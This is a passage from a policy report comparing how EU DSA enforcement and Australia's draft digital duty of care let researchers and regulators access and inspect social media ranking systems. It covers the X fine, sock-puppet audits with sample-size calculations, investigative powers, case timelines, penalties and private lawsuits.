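On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists two grounds other than researchers' access to platform data: the paid blue checkmark deceived users, and X's advertising archive was not transparent or reliable enough for researchers to examine.

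The remaining ground concerned Article 40(12). X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping (using software to copy information from web pages). The company's own access procedure was "fraught with obstacles", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to deal with the researcher-access and advertising breaches. In February 2026, it challenged the decision before the General Court.

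The decision matters beyond X because many platforms' terms forbid scraping. If the court upholds it, a company with a poor API will find it harder to argue that researchers may use only the API. But the case took almost two years from opening to decision, and in that time researchers were unable to do some studies, including work on the 2024 European Parliament election.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached the public-data rule. It said their burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, which affected research into whether minors see illegal or harmful content. Meta denied breaching the law. TikTok said that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in direct tension with the GDPR.

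TikTok's objection has some merit, because a public post can reveal somebody's illness or religion, and a person who deletes it may not expect a copy to remain on a university server. But Article 40(12) already requires researchers to protect personal data and take only what they need. Privacy is also a weak reason for giving researchers incomplete view counts.

Researchers have also gone to court for data. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin-based non-profit, sought it from X before Germany's federal election in February 2025. A Berlin court ordered X to provide the data, but X contested the order and the election passed before DRI got access. A year later, an appeal court in Berlin ordered X to give DRI public data about Hungary's April 2026 election. National courts can therefore move much faster than the Commission, although a company that contests an order for a few weeks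 may still delay access until after the event researchers want to study.

### Australia's approved researchers

During the 2024 debate on the account ban, a senator called for researchers to have more access to data, and the Australian Government agreed in principle. The government's September exposure draft then devoted a part to research.

An "approved researcher" must work for an Australian university and have the eSafety Commissioner's approval. The research must relate to a matter in the Online Safety Act, have approval from a university ethics committee, and be of a kind the rules recognise as in the public interest. The draft lets the government make "data access rules" that set which kinds of data platforms must hand over. These rules can also cover the procedure, conflicts of interest, privacy and a ban on commercial use. Researchers may have to pay the government an application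 fee and cover the platform's reasonable costs.

A platform that broke the rules would face the same maximum penalty as one that ignored a transparency notice. The Commissioner could also direct the platform to change its practices, and the platform could appeal to a tribunal.

A more unusual provision lets approved researchers use a false identity to study an online service, even if an Australian law, or any contract or policy, would otherwise forbid it. They can open an account, record what appears and test how the service responds. They may contact other users only as far as necessary to stop the platform closing the account, so they could not befriend teenagers to find out what the teenagers see. Researchers who act in good faith are immune from civil lawsuits.

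Platforms' terms usually forbid fake accounts, and companies have sued researchers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in California over research that relied partly on scraping. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024. The Australian immunity would stop such a suit in an Australian court but would not bind an American one, and many platforms' terms require disputes to be heard in the United States. The draft also does not clearly require a platform to leave a researcher's account open, so the platform could perhaps detect and close it.

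The protection for sock-puppet accounts covers only approved researchers, and nobody can be approved yet because the rules setting up the approval process do not exist. The draft says that the rules "may" create data access schemes, so the government would not have to create any. Under the draft's timetable, this part of the law would start only when the duty of care does. The Senate committee's November report still lists both data access schemes and sock-puppet identities among the bill's provisions, so they very probably survived into the law as passed.

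### Who each scheme leaves out

| | EU, public data | EU, non-public data | Australia (exposure draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher in the country or bloc | Yes | Yes, after vetting | Yes, after approval |
| University researcher elsewhere | Yes, to study risks in the EU | Yes, to study risks in the EU | No |
| Non-profit group | Yes | Only if it does scientific research | No |
| Journalist at a commercial outlet | Probably not | Probably not | No |
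| Services covered | Very large platforms | Very large platforms | Any online service the rules include |
| Legal cover for fictitious accounts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

Australia's narrow employment test would exclude scientists at independent medical research institutes and at CSIRO, the national science agency, as well as doctoral students whose university does not employ them. It would also exclude DRI, whose lawsuits have done much to test the EU right, and Global Witness, which ran the small TikTok tests in Romania and the UK.

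There is a reasonable case for being strict, because a university has an ethics committee and can discipline its staff, while a campaign group can call almost anything research. But a university post does not guarantee good conduct. Aleksandr Kogan, who collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, was a lecturer at the University of Cambridge. The draft's provisions on commercial use and data security address this kind of misuse more directly than the employment test does.

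The EU also excludes most journalists from its data access rules, which is hard to defend because reporters have exposed many of the problems that the DSA is meant to fix. Excluded journalists can still look at public pages, but they cannot demand data from platforms.

Australia's scheme could cover a wider range of services than the EU's, including a small self-harm forum or an AI chatbot with far fewer than 45 million users. Its range of subjects is narrower, because a study of how feeds treat political parties, for example, would have to relate to something in the Online Safety Act, which barely covers elections. EU researchers can study election risks, but they have no equivalent protection when they use fictitious accounts. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, and a company could argue that a feed personalised for a single account isn't publicly accessible.

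### Studying ranking from outside

Researchers who cannot get a company's internal data can use sock-puppet accounts. They create several accounts with the same age and location, make some linger on diet videos, and compare the feeds. The accounts are designed to differ only in behaviour, so if their feeds differ by more than chance would produce, that is good evidence of how the recommender system responds to behaviour. But a script that watches every diet video to the end does not behave much like a teenager. Platforms also try to detect automated accounts and may show them different content.

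Another method is data donation, in which users give researchers a record of their feeds. In the EU, people can use the GDPR to demand a copy of their personal data from a platform and pass it on, so the researcher does not need the platform's permission. Users can also install a browser extension that records each post they are shown, as participants did in some of the experiments on users. Donations show what real people see, but volunteers are not typical users. A heavy user embarrassed about late-night scrolling, for example, may not volunteer. The records are also incomplete, because browser extensions miss most viewing on phone apps, and an exported history may list the videos someone watched but omit those they scrolled past.

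Platform APIs can supply millions of public posts, which makes them the best source for tracing how a claim spread. The APIs rarely show who saw a post or why, and the company decides which data they provide.

Researchers can find some of these gaps by combining methods. If sock-puppet accounts see 1,000 public posts and the platform's API has no record of 120 of them, the official data is missing 12% of what the accounts saw. Researchers can also use donated histories to make the sock-puppet accounts behave more like people.

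### How many accounts an audit needs

An invented audit shows why small tests often settle little. Researchers suspect that a change in ranking has raised the share of harmful posts in teenagers' feeds from 5% to 8%. They plan to collect posts from one group of accounts before the change and from another afterwards, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If every post were independent, each group would need

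n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060 posts.

Posts in one feed are not independent, because an account that gets one crash-diet video is more likely to get another. Statisticians measure this resemblance with an intra-account correlation, which is 0 if posts on the same account are no more alike than posts on different accounts and 1 if they are all the same. With m posts per account and a correlation of ρ, the required number of posts grows by a factor of

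1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 100 posts per account and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group therefore needs about 6,300 posts, or 63 accounts. Collecting more posts from each account hardly reduces the number of accounts:

| Posts per account | Accounts per group | Posts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 103 | 2,060 |
| 100 | 63 | 6,300 |
| 500 | 55 | 27,500 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 54,000 |

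Each group needs at least 53 accounts, however long they scroll. A test with seven accounts and 100 posts each provides about as much information as 118 independent posts. If 5% of the posts were harmful, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 5% from 8%.

Labelling errors further increase the number of accounts needed. If reviewers miss a fifth of the harmful posts and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones, a true rise from 5% to 8% is measured as a rise from 5.9% to 8.2%. Detecting this smaller rise takes about 1,880 independent posts per group, which requires 112 accounts per group instead of 63. The two groups together then need more than 200 fictitious accounts, which most platforms' terms prohibit.

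*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports an audit using hundreds of sock-puppet accounts created in Texas, New York and Georgia. The researchers fed the accounts videos favouring one party or the other and recorded what TikTok recommended between 30 April and 11 November 2024. Across 323 experiments, the accounts watched about 394,000 videos.

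Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their side than accounts that started with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. The pattern appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views and other measures of popularity.

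The experiments averaged about 1,220 videos each. If the correlation within an account were 0.05, the 394,000 videos would carry about as much information as 6,400 independent ones, still enough to detect fairly small differences. A large sample does not show what caused a difference, however. TikTok might have weighted something in a way that favoured Republican videos, or real viewers might have responded to those videos in ways the popularity measures did not capture, such as watching them for longer. Telling these explanations apart would require TikTok's own predictions and watch-time records, which a vetted researcher could now request in the EU.

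## How regulators inspect a ranking system

Researchers who find that TikTok recommends more videos from one party than the other cannot look inside the company to learn why, but a regulator can order it to explain and punish it for refusing. The EU and Australia have given their regulators these powers, although the EU's give more access to the software itself. A regulator that frames its question badly can still receive thousands of pages that do not explain why a 17-year-old saw a crash-diet video.

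### What a regulator needs to see

A regulator that requests only the source code of a modern ranking system may not learn how it orders content. Much of the code just moves data around. The prediction model's behaviour depends on the data the company trained it on, and the ranking weights often sit in a separate settings file that staff can change without editing the code.

In January 2026, X published code for its new ranking system, based on the AI model Grok. The code shows which actions the system predicts, but X left out the weights' values, which Twitter had published in 2023.

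Regulators also need to know more than the weights, because retraining the model can change the ranking. In the invented example of the friend's band rehearsal and the stranger's crash-diet video, the rehearsal scores 0.25 and the diet video 0.20 at a weight of 0.1 per predicted minute of viewing. If the company retrains its model on a month in which dieting videos held teenagers' attention, the predicted viewing time for the diet video might rise from 1.5 minutes to 2.2. The diet video would then score 0.05 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.27 and rank first, with the same code and weights.

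A regulator needs the trained model, the date it went live, and a list of its input features, which are the facts about the user and the post that the model receives. The list lets the regulator quickly check a feed that is supposed to work without profiling, because the model behind that feed should not receive the user's viewing history. Logs record what the system did for real people, including the posts it considered and rejected.

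Records of internal experiments are probably the most valuable, because they show what happened to users when the company changed something. Regulators usually need help from the staff who ran the experiments to interpret them, because an input with a name like "quality_v7" might measure accuracy or just how long people watched.

### From a document request to the regulator's own tests

A regulator usually starts by asking for documents. Article 67 of the DSA lets the Commission make a simple request or issue a binding decision. A company that receives a simple request risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, while one that receives a decision can also be fined for not answering. The Commission can send either to other businesses that may hold relevant information, including the platform's auditors.

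A regulator can request documents that show what the company knew and who approved a change. The company can frustrate the request by reading it narrowly, sending far too much, or routing sensitive research through its lawyers and then claiming legal privilege. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had interfered with research into children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied. Precise requests are harder to evade, so a regulator might ask for "every experiment since January that changed the weight on watch time for under-18s, including those you stopped early" instead of a description of the company's approach to minors.

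Next, the regulator has the company explain the system. Article 40(1) requires very large platforms to give the Commission, or the Digital Services Coordinator in their home country, the data needed to check compliance. Under Article 40(3) they must also explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their recommender systems. A good explanation covers why a weight has its value and what the company tried before. A company can send a policy manager who has never seen the code, so the regulator should ask for the engineers by role and compare their account with the logs. Outside an inspection, the Commission can interview people only if they agree. In 2024 it opened an anonymous whistleblower channel, which may reach staff the company would rather not send.

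Article 72, which covers monitoring, lets the Commission order a company to keep all the documents needed to assess compliance. This retention order preserves evidence but does not by itself give the Commission any information. It also cannot help with records that the company had already deleted or never made, and staff may switch to disappearing messages. In 2023 a US judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for an antitrust case because it had let staff decide whether to turn off automatic deletion.

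Keeping every log would also be expensive. Suppose 45 million people each open an app 12 times a day and the software scores 500 posts each time. That makes 270 billion scores a day. At 100 bytes each, a complete record takes 27 terabytes a day, or almost 10 petabytes a year. If a regulator ordered the platform to keep one session in a thousand, the logs would take only about 27 gigabytes a day and still cover 540,000 sessions, which is plenty for most questions.

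Investigators with access to a company's interfaces can run their own queries instead of waiting for answers. Article 72 also lets the Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. A content interface rarely shows investigators or researchers why a post spread, and it may return incomplete data.

Article 69 of the DSA lets the Commission inspect a platform's premises, copy records, seal rooms, and demand on-the-spot explanations of its IT systems and algorithms. Outside experts can accompany the inspectors. The main advantage is surprise, since staff have less time to agree on an answer. But an office in Dublin or Paris may hold mostly sales and policy staff, with the model on servers elsewhere. No such inspection seems to have become public.

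French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in July 2025 into suspected manipulation of X's algorithm. X refused to hand over the algorithm and live data on users' posts, and called the case politically motivated. The prosecutors searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026.

Finally, a regulator can test the service itself, usually with sock-puppet accounts, to see what the ranking produces without relying on the company's word. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined selected DSA audit reports and found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth. It recommends that auditors also simulate users and analyse how the algorithm responds.

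A platform might recognise the test accounts and treat them better than ordinary ones. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut its cars' pollution until the tests ended. The best defence is to combine test accounts with the platform's own logs. If investigators run 200 accounts for a month and then demand the logs for those accounts, they can check whether the logged feeds match what they saw and whether the platform had marked the accounts as suspicious.

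Investigators can learn still more from a replay, in which the company feeds old logged sessions through two versions of its ranking system. Suppose it replays 10,000 teenagers' sessions, and crash-diet videos take 2,000 of the 100,000 top-ten places under the old weight on watch time and 3,500 under the new one. Investigators can see this rise from 2% to 3.5% without any teenager having to see the extra videos. A replay can't show how people would have behaved after weeks of the new feed, because the logs record only their reactions to the old one. British law expressly allows Ofcom to require a company to run a test and let Ofcom watch the results remotely. The Commission can probably get the same result under Article 72, which gives it power over databases and algorithms but doesn't mention replays.

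### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission has its own specialists to interpret the information it collects. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville launched in April 2023 to support DSA enforcement and study the effects of platforms' algorithms, according to the centre's *About ECAT* (2026). The centre runs technical tests on algorithmic systems and analyses companies' risk assessments and audits, as Digital Watch's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* describes.

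The centre advises and has no enforcement powers, so its scientists depend on the Commission to obtain data. Being part of the Commission lets them work on confidential files that university researchers could not see, but outsiders can't check much of that work until the Commission publishes a decision.

### The X investigation

The X case is the best-known attempt to use these powers on a feed. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, one of the Commission's main concerns was how X assessed and reduced the spread of illegal content.

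On 17 January 2025 the Commission took three further steps aimed at ranking. It gave X until 15 February to hand over internal documents on its recommender system and any recent changes to it. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs so that its staff could examine content moderation and how accounts go viral (Silicon Republic, *EU demands internal documents from X over DSA probe*). Finally, it ordered X to keep information on future changes to its algorithms until 31 December 2025 (JURIST, *European Commission requests information from X under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the aim was to "shed light" on whether the system complied with the DSA (EUbusiness, *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*).

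The three measures complement one another. Two Australian academics, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, found that views of Elon Musk's posts on X more than doubled from mid-July 2024, around the time he endorsed Donald Trump. An API could confirm the increase, but only internal records could show whether somebody had changed the ranking or people had become more interested in Musk. The retention order came six months after the increase and covered future changes, so the Commission would depend on X still having its records from July.

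X then replaced the system under investigation with the one based on Grok. In January 2026 the Commission extended the case to the new system (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Earlier that month it had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The documents due in February 2025 describe a ranking system X no longer uses. The Commission can still use them to prove a past breach, because X had to assess its risks at the time, but they are of little help in deciding what X should change now.

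The new system may also be harder to explain. X says it removed the hand-designed input features and that the model learns what matters from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. Investigators can no longer ask what each feature is for, so experiments and replays matter more.

In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan appears to concern the December 2025 decision on checkmarks, advertising and researcher access. Nearly three years after opening the case, the Commission seems to have announced no findings on X's recommender system. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, still treated the Grok investigation as a test of enforcement on 3 December. She worries that if regulators cannot act effectively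 on sexual images of children, they will do no better on content whose harm people dispute.

The Commission has got further with other companies. In November 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It has also fined AliExpress, a shopping platform, partly for inadequately assessing how its recommender and advertising systems spread illegal products, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. Regulators can show that an assessment was inadequate using the company's own risk assessment and some evidence of what it left out, but they need logs and experiments to prove how a ranking affected people.

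### The eSafety Commissioner's powers

The Australian Government's September draft relies more on questioning people. The Commissioner could send a notice to anyone believed able to give information relevant to compliance with the Act or a possible breach. The notice could require the person to provide documents or written answers, or to appear in person. The Commissioner could then examine the person on oath, in private, with an adviser present.

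Anyone who ignored the notice or refused the oath would face up to 12 months in prison or a civil penalty. The maximum civil penalty is a sixth of the one for ignoring a transparency notice, so the threat to individuals probably matters more for a large company. The rule on self-incrimination is the same as for transparency reports, and journalists could protect confidential sources.

An engineer under oath has a strong reason to explain clearly why a ranking weight went up. But the threat of punishment is most effective against people in Australia, and most of the engineers who build these feeds live elsewhere.

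The Commissioner could also use sock-puppet accounts, with the same legal protection as approved researchers. Unlike researchers, the Commissioner's staff could use the accounts to generate material with an AI tool, as long as the material is legal to make and possess. They could not, for example, ask a chatbot for child abuse images to test whether it refuses.

| Tool | EU, under the DSA | Australia, September draft |
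|---|---|---|
| Documents and written answers | Yes, Article 67 | Yes |
| Explanation of the ranking | Yes, Article 40(3) | Through questions to the company or its staff |
| Interviews | Voluntary, except during an inspection | Compulsory, on oath |
| Order to retain documents | Yes, Article 72 | None apparent |
| Access to databases and algorithms | Yes, Article 72 | None apparent |
| Inspection of premises | Yes, Article 69 | None apparent |
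| Test accounts | Not mentioned | Expressly allowed |

Investigative powers and test accounts were still in the bill when the Senate committee reported in November.

The lack of a power to require document retention could matter. During the debate over stronger enforcement of the under-16 account ban, communications minister Anika Wells suggested that platforms might be shredding documents. Liberal senator Sarah Henderson replied that the minister had no factual basis for saying so, and that the government should have included powers over documents before the ban took effect, according to The Nightly. Henderson's second point is sound whether or not her first is true. The draft duty of care requires companies to keep their risk assessments, but experiment logs and chat messages are not obviously part of those.

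The draft's compulsory notices don't cover the account ban. The separate bill on enforcing the ban would fill that gap, and its powers would extend to app stores and age-check providers (Maguire, 2026, *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*). The Senate committee considered those powers "necessary" for effective investigation, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*. Andrew Bushnell of the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, called the powers a licence for "regulatory fishing expeditions" in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026).

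The same criticism applies to the duty of care, since the draft would give the Commissioner real power over companies and their staff by allowing demands for information without first suspecting a breach. But the harm a ranking system does is often invisible from outside, so a regulator that had to show suspicion first might never get to inspect the system. Limiting each notice to a stated period and a stated change would address much of this criticism.

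### X Corp v eSafety Commissioner

X has already tested how far an Australian notice binds a foreign company. In February 2023 the Commissioner sent Twitter a notice asking how it was dealing with child sexual abuse material. Three weeks later, before the answers were due, Twitter Inc. merged into a new company, X Corp. X Corp then answered some questions incompletely and others not at all. It argued that the notice did not bind it because Twitter Inc. no longer existed.

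The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, holding that under the law of Nevada, where the merger took place, X Corp had taken over Twitter's obligations, including the duty to answer the Australian notice. An appeal failed in July 2025. Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner, warned after the first ruling that the opposite result might have let foreign companies escape Australian obligations by merging.

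The ruling closes a loophole, but 29 months passed between the notice and the end of the appeal. In that time, a platform asked about a ranking change could have replaced its model several times. The case also concerned only whether X had to answer, and left open how much detail about a ranking system a company has to give.

### ACCC v Trivago

An Australian court has examined a ranking algorithm in detail, though under consumer law. Trivago, a German company, runs a site that compares hotel prices from different booking sites. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued it in 2018 for misleading people into thinking the site would identify the cheapest rates.

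Computer-science experts gave evidence on how Trivago's algorithm weighed its inputs. The court found that the algorithm gave significant weight to the fee each booking site paid Trivago per click. In 66.8% of listings, Trivago gave the top position to an offer that was not the cheapest available for that hotel. The judge ruled against Trivago in January 2020, 17 months after the ACCC sued, and an appeal failed that November.

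The Trivago case shows that a court can judge a ranking system without understanding every line of it. The experts needed Trivago's data and enough information about the weights to identify what drove the order, and calculating the 66.8% figure required only a count of listings. Because the algorithm kept changing, the court judged it over a past period.

Trivago was an unusually clear case because its advertising could be compared directly with its results. A duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" does not provide such a clear standard for comparison. The method would work best elsewhere when a platform has made a claim that can be checked, for example in a risk assessment. If a company tells eSafety that it demotes crash-diet videos for teenagers, experts can compare the videos' positions with and without the demotion.

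### Staff, money and skill

The Commission charges very large platforms an annual fee for supervision. The fees it set in late 2024 came to about €58 million, up from about €45 million a year earlier. The Commission had roughly 120 people working on the DSA in 2024 and aimed for about 200 by the end of 2025. With about 25 very large services, 200 people would be about eight per service, including lawyers and support staff. The centre in Seville adds a few dozen specialists.

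Australia's 2023 budget raised eSafety's permanent funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year. The agency has roughly 200 staff, many of whom handle complaints, remove abusive material or run education programmes. It has no public equivalent of the Seville centre, and the duty of care covers nearly every online service.

Meta spent about US$44 billion on research and development in 2024, or US$120 million a day. The Commission's annual fees would cover about half a day of that, and eSafety's budget less than six hours. This exaggerates the gap, because much of Meta's spending goes on things other than feeds, such as virtual reality. A regulator also needs only to ask a few good questions and understand the answers, not match a company's engineers. But someone who can read ranking logs can usually earn far more at a platform than at a regulator.

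eSafety's leadership is changing as well. The government may replace the single Commissioner with a committee to handle enforcement of the duty of care, according to McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*. Inman Grant, who has carried much of the work so far, is leaving. A committee could bring in technical expertise and would be harder to pressure than one person, though a new body might need much of the transition year just to get organised.

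The draft would require the eSafety Commissioner to publish enforcement priorities every year, which would help a small agency explain why it examines some services, such as TikTok, and not others. The requirement skips the financial year in which it begins, so if the duty starts in late November 2027, the first statement will not be due until after July 2028. Sharing work with other regulators would save more money. A platform's ranking system is often similar across countries, so eSafety could ask for the tests a company has already run for the European Commission instead of designing its own.

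### Trade secrets, changing models and companies abroad

Companies object that ranking weights are trade secrets. The DSA requires regulators to take account of trade secrets when they use the data, and officials have a duty of professional secrecy. But a platform can't refuse the Commission on this ground, and it has a right to ask for changes to a data request only when the data is for researchers. The Australian draft likewise lists no exception for trade secrets, though it makes oral examinations private.

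Confidential documents can become public, though the regulator is not always the source. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) against X is marked "Sensitive", with an instruction to share it only with people who need to know. But the US House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed technology companies about their dealings with foreign regulators, has published it online. A regulator could inspect a model on the company's own secure system and take away only the results, so that it holds no copy of the weights that could leak.

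Constant model changes are a bigger practical problem, since a large platform may retrain its models every day. The regulator can ask for the version that ran on particular dates and a sample of logs from those dates. Platforms generally have to track versions anyway so their engineers can undo a change that goes wrong. The Australian requirement to assess a risky change before making it could add a written record of why the company made it, if Parliament kept the draft's wording.

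Distance is a bigger problem for Australia than for the EU, where most of the largest platforms have an office and those without one must appoint a legal representative. The Australian draft would let the Commissioner require a company to name a contact person who lives in Australia. Serving a notice on that person would count as serving it on the company, which would prevent arguments about whether a document reached the right office. To bring an engineer from California to Sydney, the Commissioner would still need the company to cooperate, or would have to make refusing to answer more expensive than answering.

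## Penalties, lawsuits and political resistance

A company needs to expect to pay if it refuses to explain its feed or keeps a harmful ranking weight without a good reason. The European Commission can itself fine a very large platform, which can then challenge the fine in court. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner has to ask a court to impose the largest penalties. Australians will also be able to sue platforms for compensation, as Europeans already can under the DSA.

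### The steps in an EU case

A case against a very large platform usually goes through these stages:

1. The Commission opens formal proceedings. From then on, national coordinators cannot pursue the platform for the same suspected breach.
2. If users face an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures. It threatened to do so over TikTok Lite's rewards, which TikTok then suspended itself.
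3. The Commission sends preliminary findings. The company can see the Commission's file and has at least 14 days to reply.
4. The company may offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promises.
5. Otherwise, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to end the breach. If the company acted intentionally or negligently, the Commission can also fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

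The maximum fine for giving incorrect or misleading information is 1% of turnover. If a company does not comply with a decision, the Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. As a last resort, a national court can temporarily block a service, but only if the breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, which would not include a feed that keeps teenagers awake.

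The DSA sets no deadline for any of this, and the time taken varies widely:

| Case | Opened | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| AliExpress, part of the case | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025 | 15 months |
| TikTok's advertising archive | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 21½ months |
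| X's checkmarks, advertising archive and researcher access | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | 23½ months |
| TikTok's addictive design | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | 23½ months |
| TikTok's "rabbit hole effect" | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | 33 months |

The cases closest to ranking have taken the longest. Investigators could check whether an advertising archive worked, but a case about ranking depends on internal data and expert evidence that the company will contest. A faster decision based on weaker evidence could be worse, because the General Court can cancel the decision or change the fine in either direction.

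### The steps in an Australian case

The Australian government planned to give services a chance to fix their systems before punishing them. According to Biometric Update, the planned powers include formal warnings, remedial directions, enforceable undertakings, infringement notices, injunctions and civil penalties.

A formal warning requires no payment. A remedial direction requires a company to do or stop doing something. Under the draft, the penalty for ignoring certain directions could be as large as the penalty for breaching the duty of care, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. An enforceable undertaking resembles the EU's binding commitments, except that the regulator must go to court if the company breaks it. An infringement notice lets a company avoid a court case by paying a set amount. eSafety issued X a notice of this kind for A$610,500 in 2023. X did not pay, so the dispute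 went to court.

The steps need not come in this order. Under the take-down rules in the Australian Government's September draft, the Commissioner "may" issue a formal warning but does not have to. If the duty of care works the same way, the Commissioner could take a serious case straight to court.

In Australia, a court must find a breach before a company pays a civil penalty, so companies get an independent hearing earlier than they do in the EU. But the process can be just as slow. In April 2022, a court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million over its hotel ranking, 44 months after the competition regulator sued. By then the ranking was several years old.

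### How large the fines can be

The government first proposed a maximum of 60,000 penalty units for breaching the duty. A penalty unit is an amount that Australian law uses to set fines, so that Parliament does not have to amend every Act for inflation. Companies face five times the maximum for individuals. Telecompaper gives the resulting maximum as A$109.2 million, which implies a unit of A$364:

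60,000 × A$364 × 5 = A$109.2 million.

At A$330, the value before inflation adjustments in July 2026, the maximum would have been A$99 million.

The deal between Labor and the Greens added a penalty limit of 5% of global revenue. Stan and Braue both describe the penalty in the final law as A$109 million "or up to" 5%, which leaves unclear how the two limits combine. The lower limit cannot be the one that applies, because fines could then never exceed A$109 million, and both parties to the deal described multibillion-dollar fines. The higher limit may apply, or 5% may replace the old limit, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) suggests when it describes an increase from A$109 million to 5%.

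The two readings differ only for companies with revenue below A$2.184 billion, the point at which 5% equals A$109.2 million:

| Annual global revenue | Maximum if the larger amount applies | Maximum if 5% replaces the old limit |
|---|---|---|
| A$100 million | A$109.2 million | A$5 million |
| A$1 billion | A$109.2 million | A$50 million |
| A$2.184 billion | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million |
| A$10 billion | A$500 million | A$500 million |

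The maximum fine seems more likely to be the larger amount. Australia's consumer and privacy laws both set the maximum as the highest of several amounts. In the Australian Government's *Doorstop, Canberra*, communications minister Anika Wells said the fines would be like those in consumer law. The other reading would also have lowered the maximum for a small but dangerous service, which neither Labor nor the Greens said they wanted.

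Meta had revenue of about US$201 billion in 2025. The Australian limit of 5% would be about US$10 billion, or 18 days of revenue, and the EU limit of 6% would be about US$12 billion, or 22 days. The original Australian maximum was US$72 million, or about three hours of revenue. The EU's periodic penalty could reach US$27.5 million a day.

Wells said the Australian limit fell between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%, and that European courts tend to award only part of the maximum. The Commission sets DSA fines and the courts review them, but Wells is right that the maximum is a poor guide to the likely fine. Australian courts generally set civil penalties no higher than reasonably necessary to deter further breaches. A feature that earns Meta US$50 million a year would not obviously justify a US$10 billion penalty, although US$72 million might have been too little if the feature ran for several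 years.

### The right to sue

The government's original bill had no dedicated right to compensation. In early November, more than 80 community organisations and prominent academics called for one, according to The Point's *Australians should be able to sue platforms over online harm* (2026). The Greens then made this right a condition of their support. Individuals and groups will be able to sue a company that breaches its duty of care, without waiting for the Commissioner to act.

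So (2026) reports in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* that Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, argued that regulators' fines may not always be enough to change the behaviour of the largest companies. Private lawsuits also make enforcement less dependent on the Commissioner's budget and priorities. Johnson and Ambrose warned the Senate committee that a private right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits. That risk is probably smaller in Australia than in the United States, because the losing side in an Australian court usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. This rule will also discourage people with good claims, unless a law firm or litigation funder takes on the financial risk.

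The deal also provides for an independent ombudsman, according to The Point's *Big Tech faces billion-dollar fines and lawsuits under sweeping safety reforms* (2026). Stan describes an external complaints body that will give people a faster option alongside the courts. The reported terms don't specify whether its decisions will bind companies or whether it can award money. The ombudsman would be most useful for problems too small to justify a lawsuit, such as a feed setting that keeps resetting.

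Article 54 of the DSA gives users the right to seek compensation for "any damage or loss" they suffer because a provider breached its obligations. It leaves the details to EU and national law, so rules on evidence and time limits may differ between member states. Consumer groups can also bring collective actions. In 2025, the Dutch foundation SOMI filed such actions in Berlin against TikTok and X, relying partly on the DSA.

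The two rights may cover different kinds of harm. Taylor reports in *Lawyers Weekly* that the Australian changes could help people claim for "recognised psychological harm". Australian negligence law generally excludes ordinary distress. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people can claim for non-material damage under the GDPR without showing that it was serious. If it took the same view of Article 54 of the DSA, people in the EU might recover a small sum for weeks of anxiety, while Australians might need a diagnosis to claim.

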